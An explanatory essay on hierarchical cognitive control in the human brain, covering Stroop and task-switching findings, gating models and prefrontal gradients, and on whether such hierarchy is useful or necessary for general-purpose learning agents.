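# Can brain-like hierarchical cognitive control guide the design of general-purpose learning agents?

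## What is cognitive control, and what does it mean to call it hierarchical?

Cognitive control, also called executive function, is the ability to guide thought and action by a goal or context held in mind, overriding habit when necessary. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think it is hierarchical, meaning that broad goals govern narrower ones, and they have looked for this hierarchy in the frontal lobes and, more recently, in the cerebellum. Some AI researchers suspect that a machine would need something similar to learn many kinds of tasks.

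Suppose someone is making coffee at 9:40 and has an appointment at 10:00. Their goal is the result they want, a cup of coffee. Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, also use making coffee as an example, in which the overall goal runs in the background while smaller goals, such as grinding beans or pouring water, come up along the way. The context is everything else that bears on what to do next. Some of it is visible, like the clock, but the person has to remember the appointment because nothing in the kitchen shows it. That memory leads them to fill a travel cup instead of sitting down with a mug.

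The core of cognitive control is that behaviour depends on something held in mind. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, describes it as people's ability to respond differently to the same input depending on their goals. In one of his examples, two parents on a couch switch from talking to texting because their child might overhear them discussing a surprise gift, although nothing in the room has changed. Cognitive control is usually contrasted with automatic behaviour, a fast, well-practised response that a stimulus triggers whatever the person's current goal. Badre warns against calling such behaviour uncontrolled. A goalkeeper's dive is very tightly controlled, but it is determined by the flight of the ball, without deliberation. Cognitive control also includes using feedback, as people keep track of their errors, effort and rewards and adjust.

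A task set is the collection of rules, linking stimuli to responses, in force for the current task. For example, when a kettle boils, a person pours at once if they are making black tea but waits half a minute if they are making coffee. According to Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a task set must contain the relevant stimuli, the available responses, and the mapping from stimuli to responses.

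### Two laboratory tests

The Stroop test puts a goal, naming an ink colour, in conflict with a habit, reading the word. In the original experiments, reported in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935), 100 students named the colours of 100 solid squares and the ink colours of 100 words. Each word spelled the name of some other colour, so the right answer to "red" in blue ink was "blue". The squares took 63.3 seconds on average and the words took 110.3 seconds, an increase of 74 percent. The students left few errors uncorrected, so they were generally able to follow the goal despite the habit, but more slowly.

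When 70 other students read colour words aloud, conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, which was not a reliable difference. Reading is a stronger habit than colour naming, so it dominates without support from a goal. But habits can change with practice. In a third experiment, several days of practice at naming the conflicting ink colours cut the time needed for that task by about a third.

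Task switching experiments instead test how much performance suffers when people change which rules they apply. In an early version from 1927, Arthur Jersild had people add six to every number in a list, subtract three from every number, or alternate between the two. In experiments of this kind, people take longer on the mixed lists. But as Kiesel and colleagues explain, that result is ambiguous, because a mixed list also requires people to keep two task sets in mind, and the extra load could slow them down even if switching itself did not.

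Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell avoided this problem in 1995. They showed a letter and a digit together, such as "A7", in one of four quadrants of a screen, and moved the pair clockwise from trial to trial. In the upper quadrants, people judged whether the digit was odd or even. In the lower ones, they judged whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The tasks therefore came in runs of two, and the experimenters could compare the first trial of a run with the second while memory load stayed the same. People were slower and made more errors on the first trial, even though the order was entirely predictable and the screen position indicated the task. When the gap between trials was constant throughout a block, longer gaps reduced this switch cost but did not eliminate it.

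People can respond much more slowly and make more errors when they switch tasks. In *High and Low Media Multitaskers Differ* (2025), where a cue announced the task on each trial, responses took an average of 718 milliseconds when the task repeated and 1,200 when it changed, and errors rose from 6 to 9.4 percent. Psychologists attribute these effects to the time needed to set up the new task set, interference from the old one, or both.

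Neither test measures control as a whole. In *Convergent Validity of Experimental Cognitive Tests in a Large Community Sample*, Dean, Pochon and colleagues (2024) analysed 23 tests taken by 1,059 volunteers and found that several experimental measures of inhibitory control were only weakly related to all the other tests. Badre and Desrochers also point out that some patients do acceptably on standard tests of executive function but cannot complete an ordinary sequence of errands. The standard tests mostly involve one simple task at a time, whereas errands require a person to keep the overall goal in mind while carrying out each step.

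### Three meanings of hierarchy

Hierarchical control is control in which a more abstract or longer-lasting goal governs the selection of more concrete or shorter-lived ones. Researchers usually study it in the laboratory using tasks built from rules. "Press left for red" is a first-order rule, because the stimulus determines the response. "If the cue is a square, judge the colour; if it is a diamond, judge the shape" is a second-order rule, because the cue determines which first-order rules to use. This is an example of task switching, which already has two levels. Further cues can govern the choice of rules in turn, so that the rules form a branching tree.

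People do seem to treat such tasks as trees. *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?* (Badre, 2024) reviews experiments in which switching at a higher branch takes longer than switching at a lower one, and others in which people impose a hierarchical structure on a task even though it brings them no immediate advantage. This is good evidence that human behaviour is hierarchical in at least one sense. It doesn't show what kind of machinery produces the behaviour, and "hierarchical" is ambiguous when applied to that machinery. *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* (Hilgetag and Goulas, 2020) distinguishes at least four uses of the word, with the primate visual system as its example, and recommends that neuroscientists use more specific terms.

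For the comparison between brains and machines, three meanings matter most:

- Abstraction: some goals or rules cover a whole class of more concrete ones, as "make coffee" covers many ways of moving the hands.
- Timescale: some goals stay in force longer than others. The appointment matters all morning, the grinding for a minute.
- Asymmetric influence: one component changes what another does more than the other changes it.

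Abstraction and timescale often go together, which is why people confuse them. *Aperiodic neural timescales in prefrontal cortex dilate with increased task abstraction* (2025) notes that the prefrontal regions with long timescales of activity are also those that abstract tasks engage most. Some theories assume this link. *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* (2018) describes the neuroscientist Etienne Koechlin's "cascade" model, in which more abstract control also spans a longer time. Experimenters can still vary the two separately. *The Function and Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2012) treats them as two dimensions of one design, with some cues that hold for a whole block of trials and others for a single trial.

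A kitchen example is enough to distinguish all three. Suppose a host gives decaf to guests who sleep badly, and keeps the decaf in the left-hand jar. The rule about guests is more abstract than the rule about jars because it selects which jar rule to use, yet the host is finished with it in a second. Leaning on a stiff coffee press for a full minute takes much longer but isn't abstract at all.

Now suppose the person has made coffee the same way every morning for twenty years. Seeing the ground beans prompts them to reach for the filter, seeing the full filter prompts them to pour, and so on. An observer can accurately describe the morning at two levels, with ten minutes of "making coffee" that include one minute of "grinding". But the person may have no mental representation of the larger goal that guides the steps. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* (2022)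 distinguishes more generally between a hierarchy of containment, which consists of parts within parts, and a hierarchy of control, in which each higher unit directs lower ones. It also describes a looser arrangement, layered control, in which levels constrain each other.

Asymmetric influence can also occur without the other two properties. Many electric grinders run only while someone presses the lid down. The switch under the lid controls the motor and the motor has no effect on the switch, but the switch is no more abstract than the motor and doesn't operate on a longer timescale.

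If more abstract rules activate regions further forward in brain scans, that is evidence that the regions are organized by abstraction. Showing that the forward regions direct the others requires evidence of influence, for instance that disrupting a forward region affects the regions behind it more than disrupting those regions affects it.

### The parts of the brain in question

The lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas, is closely linked to cognitive control. It is thought to hold the goals and rules that bias processing elsewhere in the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, may act as a gate on working memory, the small store of information a person keeps ready for use. The cerebellum sits at the back of the skull, and its rear outer part, the posterolateral cerebellum, connects more with association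 cortex (which combines information from many sources) than with motor cortex.

Even for the prefrontal cortex, "hierarchical" covers two proposals. According to Badre, most theorists accept that the lateral prefrontal cortex as a whole stands above the systems for perception and memory, in the sense that it sends them control signals. They disagree about whether some parts of the region direct others. Some theorists, including John Duncan, have proposed that the portion serving control has no systematic internal order. That view is still consistent with people being able to make coffee while keeping an appointment in mind.

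### Agents, policies and networks

In AI, an agent is a system that takes in observations, acts, and then responds to the results. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy over many attempts to increase its reward, a number that scores the results of its actions. Neuroscientists borrowed the word "policy" from this field to describe the rules linking contexts to actions in experiments like those above.

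The policy of a modern agent is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function built from simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Some networks are recurrent, meaning that they repeatedly update an internal state, so information can persist from one step to the next. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes a sequence of words or other items through a stack of layers, and in each layer every position can draw on information from other positions. When it writes, it adds each new word to the sequence and runs again. An instruction from the start of a conversation can keep affecting the output because it is still in the input.

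A general-purpose learning agent is an artificial system that pursues goals and can learn many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A robot that only makes coffee does not qualify, even if it does so well.

Hierarchy is an obvious thing to try in such a system. A kitchen robot could use one policy to choose every small movement, or it could have an upper level that chooses "grind" or "fill the carafe" and a lower level that carries out the choice. AI researchers call a reusable course of action like these an option. The second design might help because, as Badre explains, the steps of making coffee can be reused in a different order to make tea. An agent that has learned to fill a carafe for coffee should not have to learn it again for tea.

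### Three claims

The argument for brain-like control in machines runs together three claims, which need separate names:

1. The brain claim: cognitive control in the human brain has a hierarchical organisation.
2. The usefulness claim: giving a machine such an organisation helps it to learn or to act.
3. The necessity claim: general intelligence requires such an organisation, so no general-purpose learning agent can do without it.

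The brain may have its hierarchy for reasons that a machine does not share, so evidence of hierarchical control in the brain does not show that it would be useful in a machine. Human working memory has a small capacity, which is one reason the brain would need a gate to keep distractions out. A transformer can keep many pages of text available at once. Distractions may still impair its performance, but researchers have to test that in the machine rather than infer it from brain scans.

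Showing that hierarchy is useful does not show that it is necessary, either. Suppose the two-level kitchen robot learns to make coffee in a thousand attempts and the one-level robot needs fifty thousand. That would be a real advantage, perhaps a commercially decisive one, but the one-level robot still learns to make coffee. It might also have formed something like levels inside its single network during training, in which case hierarchy would matter but designers would not need to build it in. Badre wrote in 2024 that even the most advanced AI systems had yet to match the efficient flexibility of human control. AI has advanced a long way since then, and people and machines differ in so many ways that a gap between them cannot by itself show that hierarchy is what machines lack.

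The reverse inference does hold. Humans have general intelligence, so if general intelligence requires hierarchical control, the human brain must have it. Strong evidence against the brain claim would therefore be strong evidence against the necessity claim too. The usefulness claim could still be true, because engineers can use an arrangement that never evolved. These inferences assume that "hierarchical" means the same thing in each claim. A gradient of abstraction in the frontal cortex, for example, would lend little support to a machine in which one module sends commands to another.

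## How does the brain set a goal, hold it and switch to another?

In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed guided activation, an influential explanation of how a single goal could change what someone does. Many pathways in the brain lead from perceptions to possible actions. These pathways compete, and the one with the most support determines the response. A goal is a pattern of activity that neurons in the prefrontal cortex maintain while the goal is in force, and this activity adds support to the pathways that serve the goal.

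Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator because it directs activity along pathways elsewhere in the brain. This fits what often happens after frontal damage, when people can still perform the parts of a task but combine them badly. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream.

### A goal as a bias

In the hard case of the Stroop test, a person has to name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of a network model that Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published in 1990. The word sends 6 units of input along the reading pathway, towards saying "green". The ink sends only 5 along the colour-naming pathway, towards saying "red", because people have had less practice at naming colours than at reading. Each pathway has a middle stage that passes on only the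 input above a threshold of 4. The goal of naming the ink adds a bias to the middle stage of the colour-naming pathway.

| State of the goal | Support for "green" | Support for "red" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | "green" |
| Goal held weakly (bias 0.5) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 + 0.5 − 4 = 1.5 | "green" |
| Goal held firmly (bias 3) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 | "red" |

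The bias goes to the whole colour pathway, including the units that would respond to green ink. Those units receive a bias of 3 but no input from the ink, so they stay below the threshold and remain inactive. The goal makes the pathway more responsive, but the ink determines which of its units become active.

The same numbers reproduce the asymmetry Stroop found. When the person names the ink colour, a conflicting word cuts the correct answer's lead from 4 to 2. When the person reads the word instead, the bias goes to the word pathway, and a conflicting ink colour cuts the lead only from 5 to 4. The example also shows how practice could make colour naming automatic. If enough practice raised the input from the ink to 7, "red" would win by 3 to 2 with no bias.

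Miller and Cohen review recordings from monkeys which show that prefrontal neurons carry information about rules. In one experiment, each of two pictures was a cue to look left or right, and the pairing changed between blocks of trials. The largest group of neurons, 44 percent, responded to a particular pairing of picture and direction rather than to either alone. In another experiment, monkeys switched among three rules using the same pictures and responses, and the activity of over half of the neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex depended on the rule.

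Prefrontal neurons can also hold information through distraction. When monkeys had to remember one picture while others appeared, some prefrontal neurons maintained activity specific to the first picture. Activity in visual areas tended to reflect the most recent picture instead.

There is also causal evidence that signals travel from the prefrontal cortex to other areas. Tomita and colleagues cut the fibres joining the visual areas of a monkey's two hemispheres but spared the frontal connection. When a cue reached only one hemisphere, neurons in the other still responded, after a delay, to the picture the animal was recalling. Cutting the frontal connection abolished this response and disrupted performance. However, the experiment tested picture recall, not competition between a goal and a habit. The claim that a bias resolves such competition rests mainly on the model's fit to behaviour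 and on the difficulty patients with frontal damage have with tasks like the Stroop test.

### Deciding what to hold

People need to hold a goal despite distractions but drop it when they ought to change course. Damage to the prefrontal cortex can leave them stuck on an old rule or easily distracted. Miller and Cohen suggested that bursts of dopamine open the prefrontal cortex to new input. Neurons release these bursts of the chemical messenger when something unexpectedly promises a reward. If someone walking to work notices a $20 bill on the ground, the burst would let "pick it up" replace "keep walking". Miller and Cohen left open how the brain could update one item while preserving another, as when a chess player picks a new move within the same strategy.

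*Making working memory work* (2006), by Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank, addresses this with a model in which the basal ganglia operate many small gates. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The model's prefrontal cortex consists of separate groups of neurons, called stripes, each of which can hold its own item.
2. For each stripe, the striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia) has "Go" neurons, which favour admitting a new item, and "NoGo" neurons, which oppose it.
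3. If Go activity outweighs NoGo activity, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The thalamus then excites the stripe, which takes in the current input and holds it. Otherwise, the stripe keeps what it has.
4. If the result is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go response to that situation. If it is worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo response.

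Suppose one stripe holds "appointment at 10:00" and another holds "regular coffee". If a guest asks for decaf, only the second stripe's gate opens, so the stored drink changes and the appointment stays the same. If the radio mentions a football score, both gates stay shut.

The fourth step, learning from reward, matters most for the theory because it lets the network learn by trial and error when to open the gates. Without it, the theory would need a homunculus, a small intelligent person inside the head, to make that decision.

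Holding an item is also different from using it. The appointment should affect the choice of cup but not the grinding of beans. Frank and Badre (2012), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, therefore use two kinds of gate. An input gate determines what a stripe holds, and an output gate determines whether the held item may influence the response. They credit the argument for separate gates partly to machine learning, where Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used them in a recurrent network in 1997. Similar gating can also emerge in transformers through training.

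Dopamine neurons behave roughly as the fourth step requires. In monkeys, they fire in bursts at unexpected rewards, shift their response to earlier events that predict the reward, and fall quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. Frank and Badre also cite effects of drugs, brain damage and Parkinson's disease on learning and on selecting what to remember. But the separate stripes, each with its own gate, are a simplification, and the purpose of the gate is open to dispute. In *Dopamine modulation in the basal ganglia locks the gate to working memory*, Gruber, Dayan and colleagues (2006) propose a rival model in which the basal ganglia mainly stabilise selected memories against noise and distraction, and dopamine locks the gate.

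A goal doesn't have to stay active until it is needed. Miller and Cohen thought that someone who plans in the morning to buy groceries after work probably doesn't keep the plan active all day. They thought it more likely that the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular episodes, links the plan to the drive home, and that the drive then reactivates it. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, built a network that uses a similar mechanism. It stores each situation with its context and outcome, retrieves the stored cases most similar to the present one, and uses them to update the context that guides its behaviour. The network reproduced patterns of human performance in three kinds of learning task, which shows that the mechanism could work but not that the brain uses it.

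### One gate that sets another

The gates described so far work side by side, with no hierarchy. Frank and Badre introduced a hierarchy by letting the content of one stripe influence the output gate of another.

One study modelled an experiment in which people saw a shape inside a coloured box and learned by trial and error which of three buttons to press. With three shapes, three orientations and two colours, there were 18 combinations. In one version, the answers followed no simple rule, so people had to learn all 18. In the other, the colour of the box determined whether shape or orientation mattered. For example, only the shape mattered in a red box, and only the orientation in a blue one. A person who noticed this needed just seven rules: three for shapes, three for orientations, and one for what the colour meant.

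In the model, a rear layer holds the shape and the orientation, and a layer further forward holds the colour. If the box is red, the forward layer opens the output gate for shape and leaves the orientation gate shut. The orientation remains in memory but cannot affect the button press. Dopamine signals train every gate, so the network has to learn that colour belongs in the forward layer.

Frank and Badre then removed only the connection from the forward layer to the rear layer's gates. The connection improved learning on the structured version but made no difference on the unstructured one. Across 25 full networks, the closer the connections came to the correct colour rule, the more accurate the network was, with a correlation of 0.86. Performance collapsed when the researchers stopped dopamine from training the gates, so the wiring was of little use without learning.

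This supports a limited version of the usefulness claim, that a higher gate helps when the task has a higher rule to find. It is more indirect as evidence about the brain, because Frank and Badre built the asymmetry into the network, which then learned how to exploit it. The model reproduced a pattern from brain scans, in which activity in a forward region started high in both versions of the task and fell only when there was no higher rule to find, but the scans came before the model. Anatomy offers some independent support. According to *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, forward parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex connect to both the front and the rear of the striatum, whereas parts further back connect only to its rear, which is the sort of overlap the nested model needs.

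Looking for a higher rule can also hurt performance. Ten people did the structured version first. Those who seemed to rely more on hierarchy by the end tended to do worse on the unstructured version that followed (a correlation of −0.74), probably because they were still looking for a rule that no longer existed. The sample is small, however, and the researchers inferred each person's reliance on hierarchy by fitting a second model to their choices.

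### Reusing old rules or making new ones

A person in a friend's kitchen for the first time has to decide whether the coffee machine works like one they already know. Collins and Frank (2013), in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, model this as a choice between applying an existing task set and creating a new one. The more contexts a task set already covers, the more likely it is to be the first guess in a new context:

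- probability of reusing a given task set = number of contexts it covers ÷ (total number of contexts + α)
- probability of starting a new one = α ÷ (total number of contexts + α)

The number α represents how ready the learner is to start afresh. Suppose the person knows four kitchens. In three, the machine starts with a button, and in the fourth it starts with a lever. If α is 1, the first guess in a fifth kitchen is "button" with probability 3/5, "lever" with probability 1/5, and "something new" with probability 1/5.

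The person then presses the button and nothing happens. If a press would fail 10 percent of the time on a button machine, 80 percent on a lever machine and 50 percent on an unknown one, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three machines to about 19, 50 and 31 percent, so a single failure makes "lever" the most likely machine. Collins and Frank also built a version out of nested gates, in which one loop between the frontal cortex and basal ganglia selects a task set and a second selects an action. The second loop delays its selection when several task sets compete in the first.

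The experiment tested whether people build task sets even when there is no immediate benefit. Thirty-three people learned which of four keys to press for each combination of two shapes and two colours. They could have done this by memorising the four answers. Two new colours then appeared unannounced. One used the same keys as an old colour. The other took one key from each old colour, so no existing task set fitted it.

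People learned the first new colour modestly but reliably faster. With the second, their most common mistake was to press a key that had been correct for the same shape in a different colour, as they would if they were trying to apply an old task set. A learner who had memorised separate answers should have found the two colours equally hard. (The actual features varied between participants, so colour had no special status.)

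Some people may have grouped the answers by shape instead, and switch costs helped to identify them. Near the end of the first phase, some people slowed down more when the colour changed than when the shape changed. These people later showed more of the transfer that the model predicted for colour. This is good behavioural evidence that people form reusable task sets without instruction. It doesn't show that they use nested gates to do so, because the abstract formula predicts the same behaviour and includes no brain mechanisms.

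### How much control to exert

In the Stroop example, a bias of 0.5 was too weak and a bias of 3 was enough, so the brain needs a way to set the bias. One proposal is that it monitors conflict, which occurs when incompatible responses are active at the same time. A simple measure of conflict is the product of their levels of support. When the word "green" appears in red ink and the goal is firm, "red" has a support of 4 and "green" has 2, so the conflict is 8. When the word "red" appears in red ink, only one response has support, so the conflict is zero. Under this proposal, high conflict increases the bias on the following trials. Simulations of this kind match how people adjust from one trial to the next.

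Researchers have linked conflict detection to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In a brain-scanning experiment that Miller and Cohen describe, people received a cue to name the ink colour or read the word, and the stimulus followed several seconds later. During the wait, part of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active for colour naming, the harder task, but the anterior cingulate showed no such difference. Once the stimulus appeared, the anterior cingulate responded more to words that conflicted with their ink colour, but that prefrontal region did not. Preparing control and detecting conflict therefore seem to involve different regions. Miller and Cohen acknowledge that the scans do not establish that one region causes a change in the other.

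Conflict shows that more control might help, but not whether it would be worth the trouble. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen addressed this in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). They proposed that the brain compares possible control signals, which differ in which task they favour and how strongly, and selects the one with the highest value:

expected value of control = expected payoff − cost of control

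The expected payoff of a control signal is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability under that signal. For example, a correct answer might earn a reward and a mistake nothing, while stronger control improves accuracy but takes more effort.

| Control | Chance of being correct | Cost | Value if the reward is 3 | Value if the reward is 10 | Value if the reward is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
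| Weak | 60% | 1 | **0.8** | 5 | 17 |
| Moderate | 85% | 2.5 | 0.05 | **6** | 23 |
| Strong | 95% | 5 | −2.15 | 4.5 | **23.5** |

With a reward of 10, moderate control is the better choice, even though strong control would produce the fewest mistakes. A person who makes some mistakes may be giving the task as much effort as it is worth.

The theory's weak point is the cost it assigns to control. In a 2010 study by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people choosing between two sets of trials tended to avoid the set that required more task switching, as if control were costly. But nobody has a direct measure of this cost, and a researcher who is free to choose it after the experiment can make the formula fit almost any behaviour. The theory's claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate does the calculation is more contested, since activity there also tracks other things, such as surprise.

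### Why not hold every goal firmly?

Effort is one possible reason to limit control, and the difficulty of switching is another. In the example of the word "green" in red ink, a person told to stop naming the ink and read the word cannot answer "green" until the colour bias falls below 1. If the bias halves every tenth of a second, a bias of 3 takes two steps to get there (1.5, then 0.75), and a bias of 6 takes three. But a stronger bias resists distraction better while the task is still to name the ink. If a large, flashing word raised the support for "green" to 5, a person with a bias of 3 would have only 4 for "red" and answer wrongly, while a person with a bias of 6 would have 7 and answer correctly. The best strength for a goal therefore depends on how often the task changes.

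In this picture, part of the switch cost is the time an old goal takes to fade. Fading can't explain the whole cost, because some of it remained even after long gaps in Rogers and Monsell's experiment. The brain may also have to wait for the new stimulus before it can finish preparing.

*Control adjustment costs limit goal flexibility*, by Ivan Grahek and colleagues, reports a more recent test in which people did the same demanding task throughout, aiming to be either fast or accurate. They adjusted less when the aim kept changing than when it stayed the same, and less still when they had less time to adjust. A model in which control moves gradually from its old setting to its new one accounted for these results. The results suggest that some of the difficulty of switching comes from changing the control setting itself, even when there are no new rules to load.

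The small capacity of cognitive control limits how many goals people can pursue at once. Miller and Cohen observed in 2001 that no theory had explained why the capacity is so small. Twenty years later, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Sebastian Musslick and Cohen proposed that the limit is a side effect of learning efficiently.

When a person names the ink colour of a printed word aloud while pressing a key to indicate the word, the second task interferes with the first, even though one runs from ink to speech and the other from word to finger. People already know how to read aloud, so their representation of the word is connected to speech. Using it to select a key therefore also pushes them towards saying the word. A separate representation of words, used only for pressing keys, would prevent this, but the person would have to learn to recognise the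 words again.

In simulations by Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues, sharing representations between tasks helped networks learn faster but reduced how many tasks they could do at once. On this view, control exists largely to make tasks that share representations take turns. How much sharing develops depends partly on the type of training. Miller and Cohen describe a network that learned to remember places and objects. It relied on separate units for each task when it practised them separately, but more units served both when the tasks were mixed. Recordings from monkeys show a similar difference, which makes the argument more plausible as an account of brains.

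The simulations are stronger evidence of the trade-off in artificial networks than in people. A designer who wants a machine to transfer what it learns between tasks may therefore have to accept some interference and add a way to make the tasks take turns, even if the machine is otherwise unlike a brain.

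## Is the frontal cortex organised as a control hierarchy?

Frank and Badre built their network with one layer above another. Researchers have looked for a similar arrangement in the real frontal cortex mostly by studying the effects of brain damage and by using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The usual proposal is a rostro-caudal (front-to-back) gradient, in which areas at the back of the frontal lobe, next to the motor cortex, deal with concrete and immediate demands, and areas further forward deal with increasingly abstract ones. Many versions add that the areas in front direct those behind. The evidence that front and back differ is much stronger than the evidence about which areas direct which.

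### The cascade model

Etienne Koechlin and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2003. Their cascade model has three kinds of control, each of which adds information that a person may need to choose an action:

- Sensory control uses the stimulus alone. The model assigns it to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements.
- Contextual control uses another signal present at the time, such as a colour, to select which response to the stimulus is right. The model assigns it to the rear part of the lateral prefrontal cortex.
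- Episodic control uses something that happened earlier, such as an instruction given at the start of a block of trials. The model assigns it to an area further forward.

Koechlin and Summerfield (2007), in *An information theoretical approach to prefrontal executive function*, put the model in terms of information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Choosing between two equally likely actions takes one bit, and choosing among four takes two. In standard notation, the uncertainty about an action, H(A), divides like this:

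H(A) = I(A; S) + I(A; C | S) + I(A; E | S, C) + H(A | S, C, E)

The first term on the right is how much the stimulus S reduces the uncertainty. The second is the further reduction from the context C once the stimulus is known, and the third is the further reduction from the earlier episode E once both are known. The last term is the remaining uncertainty, which is zero if the rules fully determine the action.

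Suppose a person has four buttons, an upper pair and a lower pair, and each button is correct equally often, so choosing the correct one takes two bits of information. A letter on the screen indicates which pair to use, which supplies one bit. On half of the trials, the letter's colour supplies the second bit. Green means the left button of the pair and red means the right, and each appears on a quarter of all trials. On the other half the letter is white, and the person has to follow an instruction from the start of the block, which was "left" for half of the blocks and "right" for the others. The colour and the instruction therefore each supply 0.5 bits on average.

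The equation is true of any actions and signals, including those of a thermostat, so it can't be evidence about the brain. The division also depends on the order of the terms. If the instruction came before the colour, it would be worth about 0.19 bits and the colour 0.81. The model is a theory of the brain because it claims that separate regions handle these terms, with control passing from front to back.

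Koechlin's scans fitted that claim. According to *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, in a statistical model of the episodic task, the forward area influenced the one behind it. In the contextual task, that second area influenced the region around the premotor cortex.

### Rules about rules

David Badre and Mark D'Esposito proposed in 2007 that what changes from back to front is the depth of the rule. They scanned people doing four tasks:

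1. The colour of a square indicated which button to press.
2. The colour indicated which feature to look for in an object, and the presence of the feature determined the button.
3. The colour indicated whether to compare two objects by, say, shape or texture, and the comparison determined the button.
4. The task was the same as the third, but the meaning of the colours changed from block to block.

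As the rules in the tasks got deeper, the area that responded to each task's demands was farther forward, from the premotor cortex to near the frontal pole, the very front of the brain. Harder tasks tend to produce more brain activity, so Badre and D'Esposito varied the number of competing alternatives within each task to separate the effect of a deeper rule from the effect of a harder choice.

The rule-depth account and the cascade model make different predictions when a deep rule is entirely visible or a shallow one depends on the past. A tax form that sends people who live abroad to a different set of questions presents a rule about rules all at once. A waiter who remembers that a customer asked for milk ten minutes ago follows a simple rule using old information. The rule-depth account predicts activity farther forward in the frontal cortex for the person filling in the form, while the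 cascade model predicts it for the waiter.

Neither original experiment could distinguish between them. As Badre acknowledges, the top level of both experiments required people to keep track of which block they were in without an on-screen cue, so the top-level rule was also the one that depended most on memory.

### A model with the middle on top

*The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Nee and D'Esposito, 2016) varied the two demands separately. Twenty-four young adults saw a series of letters, each at one of the five points of a star. The colour of a surrounding frame indicated whether to attend to the letters or their positions. Participants judged either whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet" or whether each position followed the previous one in the order of tracing a star.

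The shape of the frame indicated what to do with the sequence. After a few ordinary trials, the shape could change for three to five trials and then change back.

| Condition | Task while the new frame was present | Demand to select a rule | Demand to hold something for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Carry on as before (no change of frame) | Low | Low |
| Restart | Begin the sequence again | High | Low |
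| Delay | Answer "no" to everything, but remember the last place in the sequence | Low | High |
| Dual | Begin a new sequence and remember the place in the old one | High | High |

For example, someone who saw "b" just before a Delay period would answer "no" to several letters. When the original frame came back, the letter to accept would be "l".

Each person did 1,920 trials over two scanning sessions. Holding information for later activated the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, selecting a rule activated the middle most strongly, and attending to the relevant feature activated the rear. The rear and middle areas responded differently to letters than to positions, but the front areas did not, as expected if the front areas handle more abstract information.

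Nee and D'Esposito then compared activity during these periods with response times. Activity at the rear correlated with response times on the current trials (0.69) but not on the first trial after the frame changed back (0.04). Activity at the front showed the reverse pattern (0.06 and 0.31), and activity in the middle correlated with both (0.62 and 0.31). This is decent evidence for an abstraction gradient running from present to future demands, although the correlations with future trials are modest.

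Nee and D'Esposito used dynamic causal modelling to estimate which areas influence which. In this method, researchers propose several wiring diagrams, turn each into equations for how activity in one area changes activity in another, and see which set best accounts for the scans. Nee and D'Esposito compared 99 models of six areas. To measure each area's place in the hierarchy, they took the best model and subtracted the average strength of the area's incoming connections from that of its outgoing ones. This measure rose from the rear to the middle, which put the middle at the top of the hierarchy, then dropped sharply and was lowest at the frontal pole.

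They also fitted a strict front-to-back model. On its own, this model showed significant influences from front to back, much as Koechlin's analysis had, but it fitted the data substantially worse than the winning model. Koechlin's group had not compared their model with other arrangements, so their result is weaker than it looked in 2003.

Dynamic causal modelling has a similar limit. It can only rank the models that researchers give it, and these models included only six frontal areas. Calling the middle the "top" of the hierarchy is also slightly misleading. The middle had the strongest outward influence overall, but when a task required more control, the changes in influence mostly ran towards it from both ends. It seems to combine plans with present circumstances as much as it issues commands.

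Anatomy gives some independent support. Badre describes Alexandros Goulas and colleagues' 2014 analysis of the known connections in the macaque prefrontal cortex. That analysis also found the greatest excess of outgoing over incoming connections in the middle, not at the frontal pole. But the human frontal pole may have no close equivalent in monkeys, which weakens this support.

### Disrupting the frontal cortex

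Disrupting an area is a stronger test than scanning it. Nee and D'Esposito (2017), in *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, gave the same task to 24 new people. In four separate sessions, they used magnetic pulses to reduce the excitability of a rear, middle or front area of the lateral prefrontal cortex, or of a control site that processes touch. They worked out from the earlier model what each disruption should do:

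- The rear site supplies information about positions, so disrupting it should harm the position task. People did make relatively more errors on it.
- The middle site combines rules with information about letters, so disrupting it should make selecting a rule harder in the letter task in particular. People did become slower in just those conditions.
- The front site holds information for later, so disrupting it should harm the conditions with a pending item. Errors increased there, and there was no detectable effect on selecting a rule.

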